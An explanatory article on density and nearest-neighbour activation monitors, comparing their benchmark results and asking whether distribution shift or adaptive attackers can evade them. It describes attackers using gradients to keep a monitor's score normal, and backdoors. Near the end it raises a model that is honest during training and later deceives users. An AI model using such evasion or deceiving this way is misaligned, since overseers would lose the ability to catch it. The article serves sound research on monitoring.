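# Can Density and Nearest-Neighbour Activation Monitors Be Evaded or Broken by Distribution Shift?

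## How a monitor scores activations against known examples

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. For each input, every layer computes a long vector of numbers called an activation. An activation monitor is a program that reads these vectors while the network runs and flags any that look out of place. For one family of monitors, the developer first records the activations that the network produces on known, acceptable examples (the reference set). The monitor then scores each new activation by its distance from the recorded ones, or by how few of them lie nearby. This method comes from the statistics of outliers. Its main advantage is that it needs no examples of bad behaviour, since a developer who cannot describe a failure in advance can usually still collect examples of normal operation.

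Researchers developed these reference-set monitors largely for image classifiers, to detect images of things absent from the training data and images altered to cause a mistake. More recently, they have tried them on language models, hoping to detect when a model reaches its answer by an unusual route. Researchers disagree about how to interpret a large distance from the reference examples. Some treat it as a sound warning sign, some object that it measures the wrong thing, and others would use it only as one weak signal among several. Much of the dispute is about whether the monitors still work when inputs change in ordinary ways or when someone deliberately tries to evade them.

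### The reference set, the score and the threshold

In an image classifier, a monitor usually reads the penultimate layer, just before the network picks a class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses a network whose penultimate layer produces 512 numbers per image, so each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. The reference set is the training set, which gives 50,000 points for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In a language model, the natural place to read is the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its contribution.

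Choosing a reference set is harder for a language model, because no list of classes defines what is normal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built a case where the right answer is known. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions that include a person's name, so that the model should answer as well as it can when the name is "Alice-like" and follow a faulty rule of thumb when it is "Bob-like". The reference set holds only Alice-like prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions. The monitor must tell Bob-like from Alice-like prompts among the hardest quarter, with names and questions that are not in the reference set.

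That gap between easy and hard is deliberate. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced it because, in practice, people may be able to vouch for a model's answers only on easy cases. So even the acceptable test inputs differ from the reference set, and the monitor has to pick out the difference that matters from several that don't. In the original version of the task, every normal prompt used the name "Alice", and Johnston and colleagues suspected that monitors were detecting the name instead of the change in reasoning. When they used sixteen names for each kind of prompt, detection with one standard score became easier on only one dataset and much harder on many.

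The monitor gives each activation a single score and compares it with a threshold, whatever the reference set. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that a high fraction of normal data, typically 95%, passes. This step uses only normal data, so the whole procedure needs no bad examples.

A linear probe reads the same activations as a reference-set monitor but scores them differently. To build a probe, a developer collects labelled examples of good and bad behaviour and fits a weighted sum of the activation's entries that separates the two groups. The probe therefore measures activations along one direction, the one that separated good from bad in its training examples. A reference-set monitor has no such direction and responds to departures from its reference data, whether they come from deception, a rare language or a typing error.

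Published detectors often combine distance-based scores with some supervised training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute a distance at each layer of the network, then combine the layers using weights fitted on a mixture of normal and anomalous images. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, feed their layer scores to a classifier trained on normal, noisy and adversarial images. Results from these full versions overstate what a monitor could do if it had never seen the anomaly it was meant to catch.

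### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a mean, in units of the data's own spread in each direction. Lee and colleagues apply it class by class. Let f(x) be the activation for input x, μ_c the average activation of reference examples in class c, and S a covariance matrix (a table of how the activation's entries vary together) that all classes share. The squared distance is

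D²(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

so each input gets its distance to the nearest class. To estimate S, one subtracts from every reference activation the mean of its own class and pools what is left.

Lee and colleagues expected this to work because of the form of the classifier's last step, the softmax, which turns a linear function of the activation into class probabilities. If each class forms a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape, the probability of each class given an activation has exactly this form, because the term quadratic in the activation is the same for every class and cancels. They inferred that a trained classifier's activations might form such clouds. The inference is loose because other distributions lead to the same formula. Sun and colleagues later ran a standard normality test on each class's activations, and the activations failed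 it.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, also regard the shared covariance as implausible, and they use another way of writing the distance to explain why it works anyway. Rotate the axes so that they line up with the directions in which the reference data vary independently. If y_i is the point's offset from the mean along direction i, and λ_i is the variance of the reference data in that direction, then

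D² = Σ y_i² / λ_i

In a two-dimensional example, the reference data have a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 along the horizontal axis and 0.25 along the vertical. The point (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3²/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 1.5²/0.25 = 9. If the data are Gaussian, 95% of them have a squared distance below 5.99, so a monitor with that cut-off passes (3, 0) and flags (0, 1.5). The flagged point is half as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is three standard deviations away because the reference data vary less along the vertical axis.

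The cut-off depends on the number of dimensions. For Gaussian data in 512 dimensions, ordinary points have an average squared distance of 512, and the 95% cut-off is about 566. Real activations are not Gaussian, so builders set the cut-off using held-out ordinary data.

The distance divides by variance, so directions with little variance have a great deal of influence on the score. Kamoi and Kobayashi measured this influence with a CIFAR-10 classifier. The nine directions with the largest variance, out of 512, were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512, while the other 503 gave 20.5%. But for detecting photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, using those 503 directions worked as well as using the full distance, and using the nine worked clearly worse. The score thus depends heavily on parts of the activation that the classifier hardly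 uses. Kamoi and Kobayashi also found that ignoring the classes and measuring distance from a single overall mean worked almost as well.

Johnston and colleagues use this simpler version for language models, with one mean and one covariance for each layer. With a language model, the reference set can easily have fewer examples than the activation has entries. Some directions then show no variance, so the matrix S has no inverse, and the builder must drop those directions or adjust the estimate.

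### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Nearest-neighbour scores avoid any assumption about the shape of the data. Sun and colleagues first divide each activation by its own length, z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, which places every activation on a sphere of radius one. For a new input they sort the reference activations by their distance from z and take the k-th:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

When activations are scaled to unit length, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The score therefore depends only on an activation's direction, and the distance between two activations is at most 2. Sun and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on the raw activations of an ordinary classifier and that normalisation was one key to making it work.

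The choice of k sets how many reference examples must be near a point for it to score low. With k = 1, a single stray reference example makes everything near it look normal, while k = 50, the value used for CIFAR-10, requires fifty examples nearby. A larger k also makes the monitor more likely to flag a rare but legitimate kind of input that has only a handful of reference examples. The monitor must store all the reference activations, whereas the Mahalanobis version stores only means and a matrix. However, modern search software can find neighbours in very large collections within milliseconds.

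### Kernel density and the local outlier factor

A kernel density estimate (KDE) puts a smooth bump on every reference point and adds the bumps up. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, do this with last-hidden-layer activations, using only the n training examples of whichever class the network has just predicted:

K(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖² / σ²)

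The minus sign makes a reference point count for less the further away it is. Here a low value is suspicious. The bandwidth σ sets the width of each bump. With σ = 1, a reference point at distance 1 contributes 0.37 to the sum, one at distance 2 contributes 0.018, and one at distance 3 contributes almost nothing. If σ is too small, the estimate is a set of isolated spikes, and normal inputs fall into the gaps between them. If σ is too large, the bumps merge and everything looks normal. Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the σ that makes the training data most probable.

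The sum covers only the predicted class because a doctored picture of a 3 that the network classifies as an 8 should look odd for an 8. Feinman and colleagues followed several handwritten digits through an attack that alters the image in small steps, and saw the density under the true class fall while the density under the wrong class rose. They expected the image to move towards the wrong class without quite reaching it, and acknowledged that density might fail for an image that came very close, which is the case later attackers aimed for.

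Each of the three scores so far measures every point on the same scale, which causes trouble when some regions of normal data are denser than others. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) introduced the local outlier factor to deal with this. Its example has a loose cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100, and one stray point just outside the dense cluster. If the stray point is nearer to the dense cluster than the members of the loose cluster are to each other, no single distance cut-off can flag it without also flagging many points in the loose cluster.

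LOF compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It first averages the distances from the point to its k nearest neighbours. If the point is closer to a neighbour than that neighbour's own k-th nearest neighbour is, the average uses the larger distance, which reduces chance fluctuations at short range. The point's local density is the inverse of this average, and LOF is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of the point. LOF is close to 1 deep inside a cluster, whether the cluster is loose or tight, and is 2 for a point with half the density of its neighbours. It has no natural cut-off, because 1.1 may be an outlier in a very even data set and 2 may be ordinary in an uneven one.

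LOF is appealing for activations because short factual answers could well form a tighter cluster than open-ended prose. Johnston and colleagues ran both LOF and the Mahalanobis distance on their quirky models.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) looks at the pattern of the neighbour distances and disregards their size. It rests on a fact about volume. Double the radius of a disc and its area grows fourfold; double the radius of a ball and its volume grows eightfold. One can therefore recover the dimension from the growth, as ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 or ln 8 / ln 2 = 3. Ma and colleagues replace volume with the share of data points within a given distance. If F(r) is that share at radius r, the dimension at that radius is r·F′(r)/F(r), and LID is the limit of this quantity as r shrinks to zero. In practice they estimate it from the distances r_1 to r_k of the k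 nearest neighbours:

LID = −( (1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k) )⁻¹

The formula uses the natural logarithm. Suppose the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the average logarithm is −0.592 and LID is 1.69. If they instead lie at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the ratios are close to 1, the average logarithm is −0.080, and LID is 12.5. The distance to the fourth neighbour is 4 in both cases, so an unnormalised k-th-neighbour score is the same for both. Multiplying all the distances by ten raises that score from 4 to 40, but both LID values stay the same because the formula uses only ratios. Lee and colleagues print the formula without the final exponent, which gives 0.59 and 0.08 for the two cases and reverses their order.

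A high value such as 12.5 means that the neighbours all lie at about the same distance from the point, with few closer in. This can happen when data fill many dimensions around the point, or when the point sits off to one side of a compact cluster. The 12.5 is therefore not a literal count of dimensions, especially as it is estimated from only four distances. Ma and colleagues had the first case in mind. They argue that an attacker can change every pixel of an image, and so tends to push it off the thin surface on which natural images lie, into a region where its neighbours come from several such surfaces.

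They give an illustrated example in which a normal and an adversarial point have the same number of neighbours within a fixed radius, the same average neighbour distance (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92), but LID estimates of 1.53 and 4.36. To save computation, they search for neighbours within a random batch of the training data, and they found that batches of 100, with 20 neighbours, could be enough. Later work found ways to evade this score as well.

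### How researchers measure success

The most common measure of a monitor's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores as more anomalous than a random normal one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC falls below 0.5 when a monitor tends to score anomalies as more normal than the normal inputs.

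AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can overstate how well a monitor performs at the one threshold it uses. The false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable inputs that the monitor flags, affects an operator more directly. If a service handles a million acceptable requests a day and sets its threshold so that 95% pass, it will flag 50,000 of them. If a hundred harmful requests arrive on the same day and the monitor catches ninety, fewer than one flag in five hundred will be for a harmful request. The 95% pass rate is also only expected to hold for data like those used to set the threshold, and the true rate may be quite different once the inputs change.

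Lee and colleagues report the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate. They count *in-distribution* inputs, those drawn from the same distribution as the reference set, as positives, so this metric is the share of anomalies the monitor catches when it accepts 95% of normal inputs and falsely flags the other 5%. It can be much lower than the AUROC. In one test, the simplest version of their method had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 54.5% of the anomalies at this setting.

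Similar names can refer to different error rates in different papers. Sun and colleagues use the same convention but report the complement, the share of anomalies that the detector misses, as FPR95. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, counts the *anomalies* as positives, so its FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies.

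### Changed populations, altered inputs and shaped models

Problems for a monitor can come from a shift in the population of inputs, from a person who tampers with a particular input, or from the model itself. Handling one of these well is poor evidence that the monitor will handle the others.

Distribution shift, in which the data a monitor receives in use differ from the data used to build it, can happen without anyone intending harm. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In a label-preserving shift ("covariate shift"), the appearance changes but the correct answer stays within the known classes, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. In a new-class shift ("semantic shift"), the input shows something for which the classifier has no correct answer. A useful monitor should flag the new class but not the blurred dog.

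Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its training images come from a single collection in the Valencia region of Spain. Chest X-rays from two other sources, one of them Hannover Medical School, are label-preserving shift, because the hospitals and machines differ but the task is the same. X-rays of hand bones and CT scans of COVID patients are *near* out-of-distribution (OOD), because they are still medical images but not a kind the system should diagnose. Handwritten digits and photographs of everyday objects are *far* OOD. A monitor should easily flag the digits, but flagging every patient from Hannover would produce needless alarms.

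Zhang and colleagues define near and far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differently for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they sort test sets by content, counting other photographs of objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. This is hard to do for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so they sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. That near-OOD inputs are harder to detect is therefore an empirical finding only for CIFAR-10, since for ImageNet it follows from how the test sets were sorted.

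Their formal definition has a similar problem, because it counts a distribution as OOD when nearly all of it falls where the reference distribution has almost no probability. If the training set contained no blurred photographs, a set of heavily blurred dogs would seem to count as OOD, but the benchmark treats such images as in-distribution because their labels are familiar. The distinction that matters to the user depends on the labels, and a distance score is computed without the new input's label.

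With tampering, by contrast, someone is searching for the monitor's weak points. An adversarial example is an ordinary input changed by less than some small amount in a way that makes the model err. One of the simplest methods for making one computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error. If there is a monitor, the attacker must also keep its score on the normal side of the threshold, and can use the same method to do so. Before scoring an image, Lee and colleagues use the gradient of the score to move the image slightly towards its nearest class, which helps to separate normal images from foreign ones. An attacker can use that gradient to make a bad input look ordinary.

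The third kind of problem starts before any input arrives. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks on machine learning into deployment-stage attacks, such as adversarial examples, and training-stage attacks, in which an attacker controls some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. A backdoor attack usually involves both stages. The attacker adds a pattern to the training data so that the model learns to misbehave when that pattern is present, and later puts the pattern into an input.

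A model can also pick up bad behaviour with no attacker involved. Johnston and colleagues stress that, unlike typical work on backdoors, mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs produced by an unusual internal process, does not assume that a rare codeword triggers the behaviour. Changing the model through training threatens a reference-set monitor in a way that tampering with inputs does not, because the model computes the activations that the monitor reads. Training can therefore change where bad behaviour shows up in those activations, or whether it shows up at all.

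### What an attacker may know

Claims that a monitor "resists attack" mean little without a statement of what the attacker knew. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) separates knowledge of the model from knowledge of the detector. This distinction is worth keeping because an attacker may have every weight of the classifier without knowing that a detector is in use.

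Attackers can be grouped into three levels by how much they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the detector exists and designs the input against the model alone. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and which features it reads, but not its parameters or training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows all of these. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) makes the same distinctions and adds that, at every level, the detector must avoid rejecting benign inputs.

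The parameters of a reference-set monitor are the layer, the threshold, and either the means and covariance or the stored activations with a value for k or σ. An attacker with limited knowledge can try to guess most of these. If they have the model and data similar to the reference set, they can compute a substitute mean and covariance and design the input against those. The substitute works better the more closely the two data sets match, and if the reference set is public, limited knowledge may be nearly as useful as perfect knowledge.

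*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends that evaluators assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, because nobody can count on keeping the algorithm secret. A defender may withhold some values, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but should justify why they would stay hidden. A defence that is robust against a fully informed attacker is also robust against a less informed one, but the reverse doesn't hold. A monitor that has caught only zero-knowledge attacks, in which the attacker isn't trying to avoid it, may therefore still fail against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the input to defeat it.

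## The case for distance as a warning sign

Nobody can list in advance every way an attack or accident might make a network fail, so a detector trained on known failures may miss others. Proponents of distance-based monitors therefore prefer to model normal operation, which is easier to sample, and flag departures from it. Johnston and colleagues make this argument for language models, which may act on cues that their supervisors can't recognise and so can't specify for a detector.

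The argument also depends on where the monitor measures distance. In raw pixels, a photograph of a dog can be far from the same photograph shifted slightly to the left. A trained classifier's last step can only separate classes with a linear function of the activation, so training pushes the activations of dog photographs towards each other and away from those of ships. When Lee and colleagues plotted the final activations of a CIFAR-10 classifier in two dimensions, the ten classes formed clearly separate groups. If activations group inputs by meaning, an activation far from every group should come from an input with an unfamiliar meaning.

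The strongest form of the argument is that a developer's evidence that a network works comes from inputs like those in the reference set, so it is of little use in judging an input whose activation is far from all of them. Such an input need not be bad. But Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that networks can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs while reporting high confidence. A detector lets the system call a person, switch to a safe state or withhold its answer. On this view, caution justifies alarms about inputs that turn out to be new but harmless. The argument depends on unfamiliar inputs producing distant activations, which most of the experiments test.

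### What a softmax classifier implies about its activations

Lee and colleagues justified the Mahalanobis distance by linking Gaussian classes to the softmax, and the algebra shows how far that link goes. Suppose that class c makes up a share β_c of the data, and that its activations form a Gaussian cloud with mean μ_c and a covariance S that all classes share. Leaving out a constant, the log density of class c at activation f is

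−½ fᵀS⁻¹f + μ_cᵀS⁻¹f − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

To get the probability of class c given f, Bayes' rule multiplies each class's density by its share and divides by the total over all classes. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels, leaving

P(c | f) = exp(w_cᵀf + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_jᵀf + b_j)

where w_c = S⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + log β_c. This is a softmax classifier with weights w_c and offsets b_c. Lee and colleagues call the two equivalent, which is the basis for their guess that real activations are Gaussian.

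A one-dimensional example shows how distance can reveal an unusual input when a classifier's confidence does not. Suppose a feature f is normally distributed in two equally common classes, with means −1 and +1 and a variance of 1 in each. The log odds of the second class over the first are 2f. At f = 10, the classifier gives the first class a probability of only about two in a billion, but the squared distance to the nearest mean is 81 and almost no data from either class would lie there.

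If we multiply both bell curves by the same positive function of f and rescale each to have an area of one, the curves may have two humps or heavier tails, but the log odds are still 2f plus a constant, so a softmax fits them just as well. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore imply a softmax, but the converse is false. The softmax determines how the class densities compare with each other at a point, but a monitor needs the total density of normal data there, which the softmax doesn't determine. The term that cancelled, fᵀS⁻¹f, makes the distance grow as an activation moves away from every class.

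Lee and colleagues also offered experimental support. They assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, and this was as accurate as the softmax. However, the same term cancels when one compares an image's distances to different classes, so this rule is also linear in f. Its accuracy shows that the class means are usefully placed, but it can't show that the clouds are Gaussian.

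Kamoi and Kobayashi also give a reason to doubt that the classes share a covariance. A softmax compares an activation with each class's weights by an inner product, which depends largely on the angle between them. Activations therefore tend to spread outwards from the origin in a different direction for each class, so their distributions are unlikely to have the same shape. The algebra also fits their finding that the score detects foreign images mainly through directions the classifier hardly uses. If all the class means have the same value along some direction, that direction adds the same amount to every class's distance, so it doesn't affect the choice of class but can still reveal a foreign image.

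### What produced the 2018 results

The score became a standard baseline because of its test results. Lee and colleagues compared it with ODIN, the leading method at the time, which uses the classifier's highest class probability after rescaling the outputs and slightly altering the image. One test used a ResNet, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. The foreign images were scenes from the LSUN collection. With the threshold set to pass 95% of normal images, the score detected 90.9% of foreign images, compared with 45.6% for ODIN.

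Lee and colleagues also tested adversarial images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that makes the classifier err. Their introduction reports that detection of these images rose from 82.9% with local intrinsic dimensionality to 95.8% with their method. Their results table gives 82.2% and 95.8% as AUROC values, which measure how well the scores ranked the images. The share caught at a fixed threshold could be lower. The attack targeted only the classifier and was not designed to evade the detector.

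Lee and colleagues added their techniques one at a time to see which ones produced the gains. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the foreign images.

| Detector | Foreign images caught, with 95% of normal images passing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 32.47% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance, final layer only | 54.51% | 0.939 |
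| With input pre-processing | 92.26% | 0.983 |
| With several layers | 91.45% | 0.984 |
| With both | 96.42% | 0.991 |

On its own, the distance clearly beat the highest class probability but did much worse than ODIN. ODIN alters the image before scoring it, so the fairer comparison is with the pre-processed version of the distance, which did better than ODIN. Using several layers helped about as much as pre-processing, probably because early layers keep details of the image that the final layer discards. Together, these two additions raised the distance's result from 54.51% to 96.42%.

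Lee and colleagues chose the settings for both additions using examples of the anomaly. For each pair of datasets, they set aside 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the same foreign dataset used in that test. They used these images to pick the size of the image change and to fit a weight for each layer with logistic regression.

Lee and colleagues acknowledged that foreign images may be unavailable in practice, and repeated the tuning with simple adversarial images instead. The effect depended heavily on the dataset. Detection fell only from 98.9% to 98.1% for CIFAR-10 against LSUN, but from 90.9% to 56.6% for CIFAR-100 against LSUN and from 91.9% to 41.9% for CIFAR-100 against house numbers. The method still beat ODIN tuned in the same way, which caught 31.6% and 12.2% in the two CIFAR-100 tests. For someone worried about unknown failures, 56.6% is a better guide than the headline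 90.9%, though even that version was tuned on some examples of bad inputs.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this problem across many detectors and cite the 2018 layer weights as an early case of the practice. They tested each fitted detector by the usual method, which fits it on half of a foreign dataset and tests it on the other half, and also by fitting it on several foreign datasets and testing it on an unseen one. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, a linear detector that could use every entry of the activation had an AUROC of 0.945 by the usual method but only 0.747 on an unseen dataset, because it had largely learned to recognise a particular dataset. A distance-based score with nothing fitted to foreign data reached 0.808.

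A set of layer weights has much less freedom than that linear detector, so fitting it should do less damage. When Lee and Kang fitted a combination of four distance-based numbers, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell modestly, from 0.822 for the unfitted score to 0.796. They found no such loss when they tuned a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation set, so such light tuning seems harmless.

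### Why nearest neighbours replaced Gaussian clouds

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption after the failed normality test, and they expected the assumption to become less realistic as the number of classes grew. They also gave a theoretical argument for the nearest-neighbour score.

With n reference activations of m entries each, scaled to unit length, the estimated density of normal data around a new point is proportional to

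k / (n · r_k^(m−1))

where r_k is the distance to the k-th neighbour. The exponent is m − 1 because the surface of a sphere has one dimension fewer than the space around it. A large r_k therefore means a low density. Sun and colleagues then assume that anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere the normal density is below some level, and never appear where it is higher. Under that assumption, a cut-off on r_k makes the same decisions as Bayes' rule applied to the estimated densities. This is a good formal statement of the case for distance, and it shows how much the case assumes. The theorem has nothing to say about an anomaly whose activation falls in a dense region of normal ones.

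Sun and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with a threshold that passes 95% of normal images. The nearest-neighbour score missed 29.15% of foreign images on average, and the Mahalanobis distance missed 37.94%. The Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five foreign datasets, including house numbers, where it missed 9.24% against 27.97%. Its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two. On Places365, a collection of scenes, it missed 83.50%, against 47.84% for nearest neighbours.

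The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the nearest-neighbour score missed 54.68% of foreign images and the Mahalanobis distance missed 87.43%. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.555, only slightly better than chance. But ODIN, which uses the classifier's outputs, missed 56.48%, so the nearest-neighbour score had only a small lead over it. That lead grew when Sun and colleagues trained the network with a contrastive loss, which explicitly pulls images of the same class together. The nearest-neighbour score then missed 38.47%, compared with 63.24% for a Mahalanobis score on the same network. Distance seems to work better when training has arranged the activations to suit it.

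The score also took little compute to run. When a random 1% of the ImageNet training images served as the reference set, the miss rate was almost unchanged, at 54.32%. Other ways of measuring isolation did worse. On a contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, the local outlier factor missed 40.06% of foreign images, compared with 11.07% for the nearest-neighbour score.

The nearest-neighbour score missed 61.05 percentage points more of the foreign images on the contrastively trained ImageNet network when the activations were not scaled to unit length. Sun and colleagues explain that normal images tend to produce longer activations than foreign ones, so two normal images can be far apart simply because both activations are long. The Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues uses raw activations and models them as Gaussian clouds. In the tests on ordinary classifiers, the nearest-neighbour score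 scaled the activations and also dropped the Gaussian clouds, so the results can't separate the effects of these two changes.

### Where the scores stand in 2025 and 2026

Müller and Hein scaled activations to unit length before computing the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, a method they call Mahalanobis++. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five foreign datasets, the nearest-neighbour score missed 48.9% of foreign images on average, the original Mahalanobis distance missed 42.5%, and Mahalanobis++ missed 34.9%. This reverses the order that Sun and colleagues found, and it suggests that the length of the activations caused much of the Mahalanobis distance's poor performance.

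The Gaussian assumption isn't true of classifiers in general, but how nearly it holds for a particular network helps to predict whether the distance will work there. In a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, nearly all points have about the same length. Müller and Hein found that lengths varied far more than this in the networks where the distance performed badly, and that the spread of activations differed between classes. In one such network, SwinV2-B, long activations got high scores and short ones got low scores whether the image was normal or foreign. The distance missed 58.2% of the images in one foreign dataset. On an older, less accurate network whose activations were close to Gaussian, it missed only 31.3%.

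Because the original distance is linked to activation length, it missed some very simple images. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of synthetic image that any detector ought to flag, such as plain black or single-colour pictures. With SwinV2-B, the distance failed to flag at least a tenth of the images in each of ten kinds. Images with little variation tend to produce weak activations, so their scores were low. Scaling the activations removed all ten failures. An unfamiliar input can therefore be close to the normal data by this measure even if nobody designed it to be.

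Later results still depend on which networks a benchmark includes. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an FPR@95 for the original Mahalanobis score of 79.11% on near out-of-distribution images and 61.66% on far ones, against 60.18% and 27.27% for nearest neighbours. *COMBOOD* (2026) describes nearest neighbours as the best performer in an OpenOOD comparison of methods that leave the trained network unchanged. In Müller and Hein's data, the ranking reverses between two versions of ResNet-50. On a contrastively trained one, the original Mahalanobis score missed 95.5% of foreign images and nearest neighbours missed 47.0%. On an ordinary one, the Mahalanobis score missed 49.5% and nearest neighbours missed 67.8%.

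The most recent Mahalanobis variants also use the distances to classes other than the nearest. A normal image should be close to one class and far from the rest, so its distances should vary more than those of a foreign image. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds the variance of these distances to the score. Averaged over three networks, it beat Mahalanobis++ on four of the five ImageNet test sets. Lee and Kang's score, VarRatio, divides the nearest distance by the variance and has no constant to tune. They compared it with older scores on 11 ImageNet networks. In the table, "missed" is the share of foreign images that pass when 95% of normal images pass.

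| Score | Near: AUROC | Near: missed | Far: AUROC | Far: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.772 | 73.2% | 0.852 | 53.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.761 | 76.9% | 0.897 | 44.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.799 | 64.0% | 0.923 | 34.4% |
| VarRatio | 0.820 | 60.4% | 0.938 | 29.5% |

Lee and Kang chose k for the nearest-neighbour score using the test sets themselves, which may have inflated its results. On far images, all three distance-based scores clearly beat the highest class probability, as proponents would expect. On near images the advantage was much smaller, and nearest neighbours did slightly worse than the highest class probability. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis++ had almost the same overall AUROC, 0.794 and 0.793, but on near images Mahalanobis++ scored 0.754, compared with 0.781 for the highest class probability.

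Distance is therefore a useful warning sign for inputs that are very different from the reference set. A low score is much weaker evidence that an input is normal, since even VarRatio failed to flag about three in five of the near images. A builder can't assume that the method that scores best on a benchmark will work best on their own network. They can at least check the lengths and class variances of the network's activations beforehand, using only normal data.

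### From strange inputs to strange processing

All of these benchmarks test the detection of foreign inputs. In AI safety, the more pressing worry is often an ordinary-looking input that a model handles in an unusual way. Paul Christiano extended the argument to this case in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

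In Christiano's example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. On trusted examples, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. On a new input, it may predict the same picture because a thief will replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the cameras. The outputs match, so the monitor has to detect that the model reached its prediction for a different reason.

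More formally, let f(x) be a measurable property of the model's output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. On the trusted data, f varies around its average for certain reasons. For a new input, the monitor measures how much of f's deviation from that average can be explained by the same reasons. This is separate from whether the input is unusual because, as ARC notes, a model may handle a strange input normally or a familiar one abnormally.

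ARC's suggested procedure allows for a slightly contaminated trusted set. If bad reasons account for at most a share ε of the cases in which the diamond appears safe, any group of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of those cases could be the complete set of good ones. The monitor flags a new input if some such group fails to explain it. With ε = 1% and three reasons covering 70%, 29.5% and 0.5% of cases, a group can leave out the third reason but not the second, so the monitor flags an input that relies on the third reason even if that reason is harmless.

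A more serious difficulty is that the monitor may flag good behaviour that is new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a model that invents a way to stop a thief will keep the diamond safe for an abnormal reason. ARC accepts that the monitor may flag this as readily as camera tampering. One possible remedy is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, both sensors show that the diamond is safe for the same reason, which is that it is still there, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. ARC had not developed this idea far, and suggests that for some uses it may be enough to flag unfamiliar cases for people to examine.

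The proposal depends on more assumptions than the case for detecting foreign images. The developer must have trusted examples in which the good outcome almost always has a good cause, and good and bad outputs must come from different mechanisms. ARC hopes that this is true of a model that answers honestly during training for strategic reasons and later deceives its users. But if one mechanism, such as choosing whatever answer serves the model's goals, produces both the honest and the false answers, there may be no new mechanism to detect. The monitor also needs a workable definition of a "reason". ARC said in 2022 that it had no adequate one, and Erik Jenner later wrote in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that researchers had still not agreed on a formal one.

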